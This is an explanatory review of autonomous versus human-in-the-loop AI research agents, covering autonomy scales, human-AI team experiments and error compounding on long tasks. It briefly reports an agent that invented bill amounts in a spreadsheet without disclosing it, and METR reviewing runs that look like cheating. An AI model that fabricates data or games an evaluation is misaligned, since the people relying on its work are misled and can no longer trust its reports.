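# Human-in-the-loop and autonomous AI in research and engineering: where people are still needed

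## Autonomous research and research with a person in the loop

In autonomous research, an AI system works by itself from the first instruction to the final output. In research with a person in the loop, a scientist or engineer can direct, correct or approve the system's work along the way. The difference began to matter in practice once AI systems could handle whole pieces of a project. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

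Research "under human direction" can involve a great deal of human work or very little. Finding out how much a project needs requires clear terms, because people who build and study these systems use "autonomous" for quite different arrangements.

### Agents, scaffolds and the stages of a project

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code runner, a browser or a file system. The model is usually a large language model, which by itself only turns an input into an output. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "agent" and "scaffold" in much the same way as here.

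An agent differs from a model that answers a single prompt because it works in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next command. If a program crashes, the agent can read the error message, edit the file and try again. Terminology varies a little. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "scaffold" only for the extra tools and calls the part that runs the loop the "harness". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "scaffold" for both, which is simpler. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent. That definition is too narrow, since an agent can also work with a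 person approving every command.

A technical project has roughly seven stages: choosing a question, planning, building, running, interpreting, checking, and publishing the result or shipping the product. People rarely go through them in order, because a strange result sends them back to the plan or the code. OpenAI sorts its research work using a list from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate. That list has no separate phase for checking, but checking deserves one because an agent is badly placed to verify its own results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of "AI scientist" systems, points out that a model's criticism of its own work does not guarantee that anyone has checked the claim independently.

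In an autonomous run, no person contributes between the first instruction and the final output. Any correction, hint or decision that a person gives the agent during the task is an intervention. Interventions differ a lot in importance, and one that rescues a project at the right moment matters more than twenty clicks on "approve". *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, uses a classification that separates judging an output ("this result looks wrong"), giving guidance ("try a smaller model before the big one") and correcting the work directly, for example by rewriting a line of code. The classification also records when the feedback comes and whether it concerns one step or the whole output.

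In human-in-the-loop work, a person can direct, correct or approve the AI's work before it is complete. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to aviation, where an operator had to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where someone had to authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses became material for further training. With agents, these roles have merged, and the person who holds them is usually also trying to do their own work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. A tired or hurried person may not take the opportunity to contribute.

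### A scale of autonomy

Engineers have long graded automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and industry and regulators use a comparable scale for driving automation. There are now several scales for research. The one in the survey *AutoResearch AI* (May 2026) has five levels, which differ in who controls the project, who carries it out and who decides whether the result holds.

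| Level | Name in the survey | How people and AI divide the work |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Human only | People choose the question, do the work and judge the evidence. Software is an ordinary tool. |
| L1 | Human-led, AI-assisted | People run the project and use AI for bounded help, such as literature search, explanation or drafting. |
| L2 | Human-verified, AI-executed | AI writes code, operates tools and runs analyses, sometimes across many stages. People set the agenda and decide whether the results are valid. |
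| L3 | AI-led, human-assisted | AI plans, executes, validates and drops weak directions. People supervise and step in when something is uncertain or goes wrong. |
| L4 | AI-autonomous | AI finds research problems and carries them through to a reported result. People keep institutional oversight and may audit afterwards. |

The boundary between L2 and L3 matters most. A system stays at L2 for as long as people must routinely verify what it produces, even if it covers every stage from idea to finished manuscript. The survey treats L3 as a frontier that existing systems were moving towards, and L4 as an upper bound for analysis.

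To illustrate the levels, suppose a researcher suspects that a small language model learns faster if its training starts with short, simple texts and moves on to harder ones. To test this, someone has to train one model in the ordinary way and another on the sorted texts, keep everything else equal, and compare the two on texts that neither has seen.

At L1, the researcher asks a chatbot which earlier papers tried something similar and gets its help with the script that sorts the texts. The researcher then writes the training code, launches the runs, reads the curves and decides what they mean.

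At L2 the researcher writes a plan with a goal, a measure of success, a computing budget and a list of things that have already failed. The agent then writes the code, trains both models, restarts any run that crashes, repeats the comparison several times to rule out luck, and drafts a report. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematics and machine learning, describes this arrangement. The agent moves from one experiment to the next without waiting for the researcher, under rules such as changing one variable at a time and doing quick sanity checks before full benchmarks. The researcher periodically reads the report and adjusts the plan. In the example, the researcher might notice that the agent matched the two runs by number of texts, so the model trained on short texts had seen far fewer words. That makes the comparison unfair, and the agent has to repeat it.

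At L3 the researcher supplies only a budget and a broad aim, in this case cheaper training for small models. The agent finds the idea of sorted texts in the literature, chooses it over the alternatives, catches the problem with the word counts, and abandons the idea if the gain disappears in a fair comparison. It contacts the researcher when the evidence conflicts or the money runs short. The researcher must also be able to rely on the conclusion without retracing every step, which is far harder to achieve than automating the steps.

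The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *The Agentic Researcher* labels its arrangement "Level 4", the highest in its own scheme, but the arrangement includes regular human review, which would make it L2 under the survey's rule. A single number also hides differences between tasks within a project. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine core contributors to a language model graded eleven kinds of development task separately, and the paper concludes that autonomy is better described task by task than as one level for a whole workflow. Nor does a high level show that the research is good. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a system in the middle of its six-level scale may make an important discovery while one at the top produces trivial or incorrect work.

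### Five ways a person can be necessary

Levels describe how people and AI divide the work, but not whether that division is necessary. A researcher at L2 may read every report because serious errors would otherwise go unnoticed, because a funder requires it, or out of habit. Asking what exactly would go wrong without the researcher helps establish whether they are needed.

The work might stop. An agent with no access to a robot cannot load a sample into an instrument, so a person is necessary to finish the task. In other cases the agent would deliver something without help, only worse, and the person is necessary to raise its quality. (Synergy, where person and AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone, is a stricter standard than the person merely improving the AI's output.)

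Sometimes an agent's output may be good, but nobody can rely on it until a person has checked it. Ding and colleagues organise their survey around this gap between an agent completing a research task and anyone being able to verify the resulting claims.

A person needs to direct the agent when, left alone, it would do competent work on the wrong thing. *SciΠvot* (2026), a benchmark of research judgement in AI agents, lists three things that research quality depends on: the model, the software system around it, and the judgement of human scientists, who currently diagnose errors and steer experiments back towards the research question. The paper treats this dependence on scientists as something to reduce, because frequent intervention limits how many projects one scientist can supervise.

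Finally, someone may have to take responsibility. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues this for research facilities, where someone must authorise the priorities and risk tolerances. Whoever has that authority also answers for the outcome of an autonomous campaign of experiments. Calculation can establish much about the size of a risk, but it can't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Unlike the other four needs, this one comes from how institutions work, so a more capable model would not obviously remove it.

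A project can have one of these needs without the others. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to speed up a slow program for calculating drug doses. The old program gives the right dose for any patient, so a test program can compare the two versions' doses and speed on a million invented patients. The agent may need no help to finish, and the test program does most of the checking, but someone at the hospital still has to approve the new version for use and answer for it if a patient comes to harm. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two laboratory examples that could both be called half automated but need people for different tasks. A liquid-handling robot that follows a script may need a person to select the experiments, while an optimisation program may select the experiments but need a person to carry out each operation.

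The dose calculator is close to a verifiable task, one whose result a program can score quickly and correctly. Ding and colleagues give formal mathematics as the purest case, because a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof) accepts or rejects the agent's output by fixed rules. Executable tests check code in a similar way. Such tasks need less human checking if the score captures what people wanted, but somebody still has to choose the score.

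One common measure of agents, the time horizon, relies on such tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The hours are those of a human expert and express how difficult the task is. METR explicitly rejects the reading that an agent with a time horizon of eight hours can work unattended for eight hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can evaluate. The time horizon therefore mainly measures whether an agent needs a person to finish a verifiable task, and it has much less to do with direction and nothing to do with responsibility.

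### The human work inside "fully autonomous" systems

The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues presented in 2024 as a step towards "fully automated" scientific discovery, generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, produces figures, drafts a paper and simulates a peer review. Published scales rate its autonomy differently. *AutoResearch AI* places it at L2, because people must still judge whether its papers are valid. Ding and colleagues, whose scale runs from L0 to L5, code it as L4, because its next step depends on the results of its experiments. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades systems by the user's remaining role, from "operator" to "observer", places it at the observer level, where the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency switch.

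Each grade is defensible because each rests on a different question, but someone who hears only that the system is "fully autonomous" cannot tell which question the speaker has in mind. People can also disagree when they use the same scale. When a second coder re-graded ten of the systems in Ding and colleagues' survey, using only abstracts and without seeing the original codes, the two coders agreed on the level of autonomy half the time. Ding and colleagues therefore treat their levels as coarse labels.

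Emami and colleagues reviewed recent AI scientist systems and found that most still leave people a narrow role, setting goals and verifying the work. In the systems that automate the full path from idea to manuscript, a person specifies the research question and evaluates the final output. These are two of the seven stages, and arguably the two where a mistake does the most harm, since a badly chosen question wastes the work that follows and a badly judged output puts a false claim into circulation. Ding and colleagues coded 24 runnable systems and found that 21 had at least one disclosed point where a person contributes, such as by supplying a topic, template or baseline, or by approving each step.

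People do some of this work before the run starts. The AI Scientist works from a topic and a template, which is starting code that already runs a simple version of an experiment. Whoever wrote the template has already decided much of what the system will measure. People also do work around the run without helping with the task itself. In METR's own evaluations, the agents work through the tasks alone, but staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable scaffold, restart runs when the infrastructure breaks, and afterwards review runs that look like cheating. None of this work gives the agent hints, but a laboratory that wanted to use the same agents would still have to pay somebody to do it.

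Selection is the easiest human contribution to overlook. If a system writes fifty papers and a person submits the best one, the person has supplied judgement that the label "fully autonomous" implies came from the system. Ding and colleagues therefore recorded whether each system's developers had disclosed the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them.

Xu and colleagues propose assessing the connected system, including people, by asking who is responsible for setting objectives, resolving ambiguities, recovering from errors and confirming results. The number of hours an agent ran unattended is not a measure of any of these. In The AI Scientist, a person sets the objective through the topic and the template. The user cannot help during the run, so the system must resolve ambiguities and recover from errors by itself. A simulated reviewer gives a first verdict on the paper, but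 people still have to establish whether the finding is true.

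## Does a person working with AI do better than AI alone?

When an agent can finish a task by itself, the usual argument for keeping a person involved is that the result will be better. Since 2020, researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI, but most lack one of the comparisons needed to test this argument.

### What a fair test needs

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for a result in which a person with AI does better than the person alone, and "synergy" for one in which the pair also does better than the AI alone. Suppose that a statistician finds 60% of the errors in a set of papers, an AI finds 80%, and the statistician using the AI finds 75%. This is augmentation but not synergy. An experiment that measured only the statistician, with and without AI, would show the improvement but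 not that the AI does better alone.

A test for synergy therefore needs three groups, or "arms": people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Researchers need the AI-alone arm to tell whether the person added anything, and the person-alone arm to tell whether the AI did, since an expert might have done equally well without it.

A fair comparison also gives the person working with AI and the AI working alone equal time, tools and money. Someone who spends a week with an agent gives it a week of computing and perhaps dozens of attempts. If the agent working alone gets only one attempt, part of the person's apparent contribution comes from the extra attempts. A strict test would spend the equivalent of the person's wages on more attempts for the agent working alone. People also often know things that the instructions leave out, such as which airline they refuse to fly with, and an agent that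 never learns them will do worse on those points however capable it is.

Even an experiment with three equal arms can mislead. Comparing the winners of a competition with an ordinary agent run overstates how well people do relative to AI, and so does giving the AI a badly built scaffold. Experiments also take months to publish, so the AI they tested is usually at least a generation old by the time they appear.

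### AI helped people more than people helped AI

The 2024 paper by Vaccaro and colleagues is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put accuracy, error rates and quality scores on one scale, it uses a measure called Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

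Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23). That second baseline is demanding because it is chosen for each experiment after the results are known, and someone choosing in advance could pick wrongly. Still, in the average experiment, the best choice would have been to leave the job to the better of the two.

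The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than people alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Results also varied by task. Pairs showed a loss on decisions, where someone chooses from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and a gain on creating content such as text or images (g = 0.19). The gain on creation is based on only 34 results and is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although it differs reliably from the loss on decisions.

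One set of experiments in the meta-analysis helps to explain the split. The same researchers tested three tasks with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. Compared with the AI alone, adding a person lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with AI reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

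A little arithmetic shows how much this judgement has to achieve. Assume two possible answers, and assume that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's. When the two disagree, the AI is the one that is right in this share of cases:

a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

For the hotel reviews, that comes to 69% of disagreements. A person who always deferred to the AI would get that share right, so overruling it only helps if the person can do better. The observed results imply that people picked the right side about 60% of the time. For the birds, the person was more accurate than the AI and only had to pick correctly in more than 61% of disagreements; the results imply about 86%. These figures are only rough, because real mistakes are related: a blurred photograph is hard for everyone. By the same formula, if the bird classifier were right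 99% of the time, the same person would have to settle 96% of disagreements correctly just to avoid lowering the classifier's accuracy.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, this time using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and the pattern is the same. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The margins of error overlap with those of 2024, so the results don't show that collaboration has become less effective.

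In the 2026 analysis, only 54 of the 451 experiments that compared people with and without AI also measured the AI alone. The review accepted only peer-reviewed work, which adds to the delay, and many of the pooled experiments are short exercises rather than projects that last for days. These experiments are a useful warning about decisions, but weaker evidence about research and engineering, where the person can divide the work with the AI instead of approving or overruling its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments with some division of labour, though other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

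Some groups of people and AI do better than either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* reports a similar advantage for mixed groups in a word-guessing game. Pooling several opinions is easier than overruling a stronger partner, since nobody has to know in advance who is right. Pooling works only as long as people are still right in enough of the cases that the AI gets wrong.

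### Early agents with a person in the loop

Experiments with agents come closer to technical work, and early results favoured keeping a person involved. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a shared workspace where a person and an agent can both edit a document, run code and send messages without taking turns. They recruited 99 people to work with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o on planning trips, analysing tables of data or writing the "related work" section of a paper. Participants then compared the joint result with what an autonomous agent had made from the initial request, and preferred the joint result in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work.

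The people who judged the two results had helped make one of them, and they knew what they wanted, while the autonomous agent had only their opening request. That difference is realistic for travel planning, because a plan that ignores the traveller's wishes is a bad plan, but it makes the results weaker evidence about whether the person was better than the agent at planning. The experiment also didn't test people working alone.

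Shao and colleagues ran a larger version in which a language model played the person, with access to hidden information about what the user wanted. The pairs produced better work when they finished, but they often failed to finish within the limit of 30 steps. With GPT-4o, autonomous runs delivered a travel plan 87% of the time, compared with 74% for the best collaborative version. Among delivered plans, the collaborative agent's scored higher for quality (0.67 against 0.59), but when undelivered plans were counted as zero, its score was slightly lower (0.49 against 0.52). The agents ignored messages, repeated actions and lost track of what their partner had said. By contrast, every session with a human participant ended with a finished result.

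*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that takes a research idea and produces code and a paper. It can run autonomously from start to finish, or in a "co-pilot" mode where a researcher reviews each stage and either lets the work continue or sends the agents back with notes. Outside reviewers, using the criteria of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, gave the autonomous papers 3.8 out of 10 and the co-pilot papers 4.38. Papers accepted at the conference in 2024 averaged 5.85.

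Most of the gain came from technical quality and soundness, while scores for the significance of the results and their contribution to the field barely changed. The researchers were also less satisfied with their papers than outside readers had been with the autonomous ones. They rated the quality of the experiments at 2.38 out of 5, against 3.2 for autonomous papers from the same model. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what the researchers had in mind.

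This evidence is thin. Each co-pilot researcher made two papers, and the average scores on each type of topic are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests that only about four researchers took part. Half of the co-pilot papers were on topics the researchers chose. Researchers could also send the agents back, giving them extra attempts that the autonomous runs did not get. The co-pilot papers came mainly from o1-mini, while the 3.8 for autonomous papers is an average over GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, all released by OpenAI in 2024. However, o1-mini's own autonomous papers also averaged 3.8.

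### Comparisons with more recent agents

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest comparison on technical projects. It describes a ten-day data science competition held in October 2025, with 17 challenges from six industries, such as predicting hospital readmissions or spotting insurance fraud. Twenty-nine teams, with 80 members in total, submitted solutions and could use any AI tools. After the competition, the organisers ran AI systems on the same challenges with no human help. The best, an agent called MorphMind based on Claude Opus 4.7, would have finished ninth. Claude Code on the same model would have come tenth, and GPT-5.5, which had a single attempt to write each program, would have come eleventh.

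All of these scores were far above the median team's, but that is a weak comparison because many teams near the middle had evidently skipped much of the competition. On each challenge, a team earned a score between 0 and 1 according to its rank, and zero if it submitted nothing. The overall score averages the six industries, so a team that won every challenge in one industry and skipped the rest would have scored 0.167, which is higher than the median of 0.156. MorphMind's score of 0.510 is more informative, because it means that on a typical challenge the agent beat about half of the teams that submitted something. The best team scored 0.860.

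The gap between 0.510 and 0.860 is the evidence for human involvement, but it has several weaknesses. The agents had ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours in total, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per challenge. The comparison also uses the best of the 29 teams that submitted, out of more than 400 registrations. The organisers had designed the data so that standard methods would do poorly and specialist knowledge would help. The teams did have one disadvantage, since they had only the AI tools of October 2025 and the agents used newer models.

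Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperformed either alone, but the competition had no group working without AI, so it didn't test whether the combination beats people alone. The teams' accounts of their methods are more persuasive. In the hospital challenges, several teams compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges and used the comparisons to build measures of stability and recovery. Others found that the elaborate methods AI agents proposed made their predictions worse, so they chose an approach themselves and used the agent to program it. Some chose a model with a slightly lower score on their own test data because the higher score looked like a fluke. Several had started with fully autonomous agents and given up on them.

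There is a similar gap in office work. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates the computers of five workers, including a software developer and a researcher, with 20,476 files in total. The folders contain old drafts, ambiguous names and several versions of the same report. The 388 tasks leave out details that the worker would have to find in the files, and an AI judge marks each result against an average of 19 criteria. The best agent, based on GLM-5.1, met about 60% of the criteria, while people working with agents met 80.7%.

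That is a large difference on realistic work, and it fits where the agents had the most trouble, in reading many kinds of file and tracing which version came from which. But Tang and colleagues describe the human result both as "human+tool" and as human-agent collaboration, and they don't compare it with a group working unaided. The people may have achieved most of the 80.7% without the agents' help.

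Only one of the newer experiments randomly assigned people to work without AI, work with its help, or leave most of the work to it. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce published results in the social sciences, find errors in the original code and propose further checks. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, teams using ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91%, and teams that let ChatGPT lead with minimal oversight reproduced 37%. The AI-led teams also took longer.

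In this experiment, the AI did much better with a person's help, but people did no better with the AI's help. Assisted teams did not outperform unaided ones on any outcome, and they found significantly fewer of the major coding errors. The journal article came out in May 2026, but a working paper on the experiment appeared in January 2025, so the teams must have used versions of ChatGPT from 2024 or earlier, the period of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The article treats 37% as a lower bound on what AI can do.

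### A figure of 68.7% and what it measures

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, recorded 48 freelance workers and four AI agents doing the same 16 tasks, including data analysis, programming, writing and design. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the workers'. In one of the serious failures, an agent that could not read a set of scanned bills invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so.

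The study also reports that teaming people with agents improved efficiency by 68.7%, meaning that the work took 68.7% less time than a person had needed alone. This figure does not compare the team with AI alone. It comes from a demonstration on data analysis work that Manus had already failed because it could not find the right files. A person found the files, and the agent did the analysis. The run would have produced nothing without the person's help, but the demonstration cannot show how often agents need such help, since the researchers started with work the agent had already failed.

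The study also compared people who chose to use AI tools with those who worked without them. Those who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster, while those who handed it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug its output. The slowdown is weak evidence against delegation because it rests on about three recordings. Only about a quarter of the 48 recordings involved AI, and a quarter of those involved handing over the whole task. Wang and colleagues also note that the people who delegated everything tended to have less expertise.

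Cost also complicates the comparison. The workers charged $24.79 per task on average, while a run of OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39 depending on the model, so the average fee would have paid for between 10 and 26 runs. Extra runs might have closed much of the gap on tasks that the agent sometimes completes and where a program can recognise a correct result. They would not have helped with an obstacle that stops the agent every time.

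### When people get in the way

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, report the opposite experience in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. In early 2026 they assumed that the best arrangement was a tight loop in which people provided ideas and judgement and AI provided speed, and they built several generations of tools around it. They directed the research, pointed the agents to the literature and checked each result before the work moved on. They say that research done this way never got far enough for anyone to judge the results.

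The two researchers then stopped directing the agents. They gave groups of agents a description of a topic or a whole field, a collection of papers and computing tools, and told them to keep making progress. A fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result. The first results came within a day. In a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and had fully drafted 22 of them, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month. The researchers concluded that their involvement had mostly made the agents stop and wait.

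They removed the elaborate software at the same time as the supervision, and most of the later output came from newer models, mainly GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Better models cannot explain the whole change, because some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available while they were building the tools. But this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and it measures the amount of output, so a researcher who halved the number of drafts and doubled the share worth reading would look less productive. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months, which makes human review the bottleneck.

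People still chose areas close to their own work or that of colleagues, and decided when to ask for papers and which of the agents' proposed topics to write up. They deliberately withheld scientific ideas to see what the agents could do without them, so the experiment did not test whether good ideas would have helped. It does give reason to doubt that frequent approval necessarily improves the work. Making an agent wait overnight for someone to approve an obvious next step delays the work without improving it.

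In chess, people once made a useful contribution when working with computers, but it faded. In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a chess program. Such human-computer teams later became known as centaurs. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at managing the programs. Programs then still misjudged some kinds of position, and a careful person could tell when to distrust them.

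As chess programs improved, there were few positions left in which a person could usefully overrule them. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, almost all games at the highest level now end in draws. As with the bird classifier, the better the program, the more reliable a person must be at spotting its rare mistakes. Chess was especially prone to this because its rules fix what counts as winning. Players can choose better moves but can't change the goal of the game, whereas researchers and engineers change their goals all the time.

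### Which results would survive stronger models

Setting the agent comparisons side by side shows how few of them measured people without AI.

| Comparison | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | No such arm | Output from the initial request | Preferred in 66–86% of cases |
| Schmidgall and colleagues | No such arm | 3.8 out of 10 | 4.38 out of 10 |
| Luo and colleagues | No such arm | 0.510 (best agent) | 0.860 (best team) |
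| Tang and colleagues | No such arm | About 60% (best agent) | 80.7% |
| *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* | 94% | 37% (minimal human oversight) | 91% |
| Wang and colleagues, one demonstration | Completed | Failed | Completed in 68.7% less time |

The 37% reproduction rate in the reproducibility experiment is the result least likely to hold for newer models. Gusev and Bernal Neira collected tests that researchers had repeated with later models, including CORE-Bench, which measures how well AI systems reproduce published results. On its hardest tasks, no system scored above 21% in 2024, but a model released in late 2025 scored 78%. A current agent might approach the human teams' rates of 91% and 94%, which would leave little room for a person to improve the reproduction rate. The experiment also showed that assisted teams found fewer major errors, and this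 result could be more likely to hold. If people looked less carefully because they had an assistant, a more convincing assistant might make the problem worse. A better model might also find the errors itself, and the experiment cannot show which would happen.

The absolute scores in *Agent Laboratory* are out of date as well. ScientistTwo, a newer system from Google, has produced 33 papers that nine human reviewers rated on a par with accepted conference papers. The guided papers of 2025 did not reach that standard. ScientistTwo's tasks came with data and a program to score the results, which already set much of the direction. No one has tested whether a researcher at each checkpoint would improve papers of that quality.

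It is harder to predict how current agents would do on AgentDS. The agents in that study used Claude Opus 4.7. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of tasks from real scientific work, the newer Opus 4.8 scored 10%, and GPT-6 Astra, which is newer still, scored 65%. A current agent with more than ten minutes per challenge would probably finish higher than ninth. But more time alone may not be enough. In earlier tests on AI research tasks, agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts when time was short and lost to them when it was long, which suggests that people made better use of the extra hours. Current models have most of the medical knowledge that helped the winning teams. The agents lacked the habit of checking the data to see whether that knowledge applied, but a stronger model could well acquire it.

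The advantage in *Collaborative Gym* is more likely to last, because part of it came from information that existed only in the user's head. However capable an agent is, it can't know that a traveller hates early flights unless the traveller tells it. But an agent that asks the right three questions at the start might need nothing more from the person until the end. In Workspace-Bench, by contrast, everything needed to resolve the missing files in vague requests was on the computer, where a better agent could find it.

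If, as the two meta-analyses suggest, people help where they are the stronger partner and do harm where they are the weaker one, then human involvement will do harm on more tasks as models improve, at least when the person's role is to approve or overrule the AI. A person can stay useful by doing a different part of the work, or by making different mistakes from the AI's, as in the medical diagnoses. None of these studies gave people, agents and mixed teams the same budget on the same tasks with current models, which is the comparison needed to find out where people still help on long technical projects. Field data, such as OpenAI's figures on how often its researchers intervene, show how much people contribute in practice but not what would have happened without them.

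## Why long tasks fail without correction

Even an agent that is very good at each step can fail at a long task when it works alone, because every additional step is another chance for a mistake to go uncorrected and spoil the result.

### How small errors compound

Suppose that a task has 100 steps, that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and that a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of getting two steps right in a row is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The chance of getting all 100 right is

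0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

An agent that looks almost perfect on any one step therefore fails nearly two tasks in three. To complete 99% of these tasks, it would have to get 99.99% of the steps right. The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, that an error on one step doesn't make errors on other steps more likely, and that neither the agent nor anyone else corrects errors.

A checkpoint is a planned point at which someone or something inspects the work, and repairs it if necessary, before it continues. Divide the task into ten blocks of ten steps. The agent gets a whole block right 0.99^10 ≈ 90.4% of the time. A checker, which could be a person or a test program, inspects each block and catches 90% of the bad ones, and the agent then tries that block once more. A block turns out right if the first attempt works, or if it fails, the checker notices and the second attempt works:

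0.9044 + 0.0956 × 0.9 × 0.9044 ≈ 0.9822

Ten blocks in a row then succeed 0.9822^10 ≈ 84% of the time. This costs little extra work, since the agent repeats fewer than nine steps on average. But the 84% depends on some generous assumptions. The checker never rejects good work, and each retry starts from a clean state and is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. Changing the arrangement changes the result considerably:

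| Arrangement | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| No checks | 37% |
| One check at the end, then one retry of the whole task | 57% |
| Ten checks, one retry per block | 84% |
| Ten checks, one retry, but the checker also rejects 10% of good blocks | 76% |
| Ten checks, one retry, but retries work only half the time | 58% |
| Ten checks, unlimited retries | 90% |

Even with unlimited retries, the agent gets one task in ten wrong, because it never retries a bad block that the checker has passed. With a perfect checker and a single retry, it would do slightly better, getting 91% of tasks right.

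False alarms lower the success rate because the agent sometimes replaces a good block with a bad one. They also waste people's attention. If the checker rejects 10% of good blocks, about half of its alarms are false, and a person who answers every alarm steps in 1.8 times per task instead of 0.9.

Retries often fail for the same reason as the first attempt. An agent that has misunderstood what a table column means will probably misunderstand it again. A person or a different model can help because they make different mistakes, as in the medical diagnoses. A checker built on the same model as the agent may share the misunderstanding and pass the bad block.

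Errors can also cluster in particular tasks. If the agent makes no mistakes on 90% of tasks but gets only 90% of the steps right on the other 10%, its average reliability per step is still 99%, but it completes about 90% of tasks instead of 37%. Checkpoints then become almost useless. On one of the hard tasks, the agent succeeds about once in 370 attempts, even with ten checks and a retry for each block. More inspection won't fix this, because those tasks need someone who can do what the agent can't.

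### A constant rate of failure

Real projects don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by the time a skilled person would need, and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

success = 2^(−T/h)

Here T is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 100-step calculation follows the same rule, since an agent with 99% reliability per step has a half-life of 69 steps.

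To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability p, set the formula equal to p and solve for T:

T = h × log₂(1/p)

For 80%, log₂(1/0.8) is about 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% the factor is 0.0145. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, which is about the longest that METR's current tasks can measure reliably, would have these horizons:

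| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if h is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 83 seconds |

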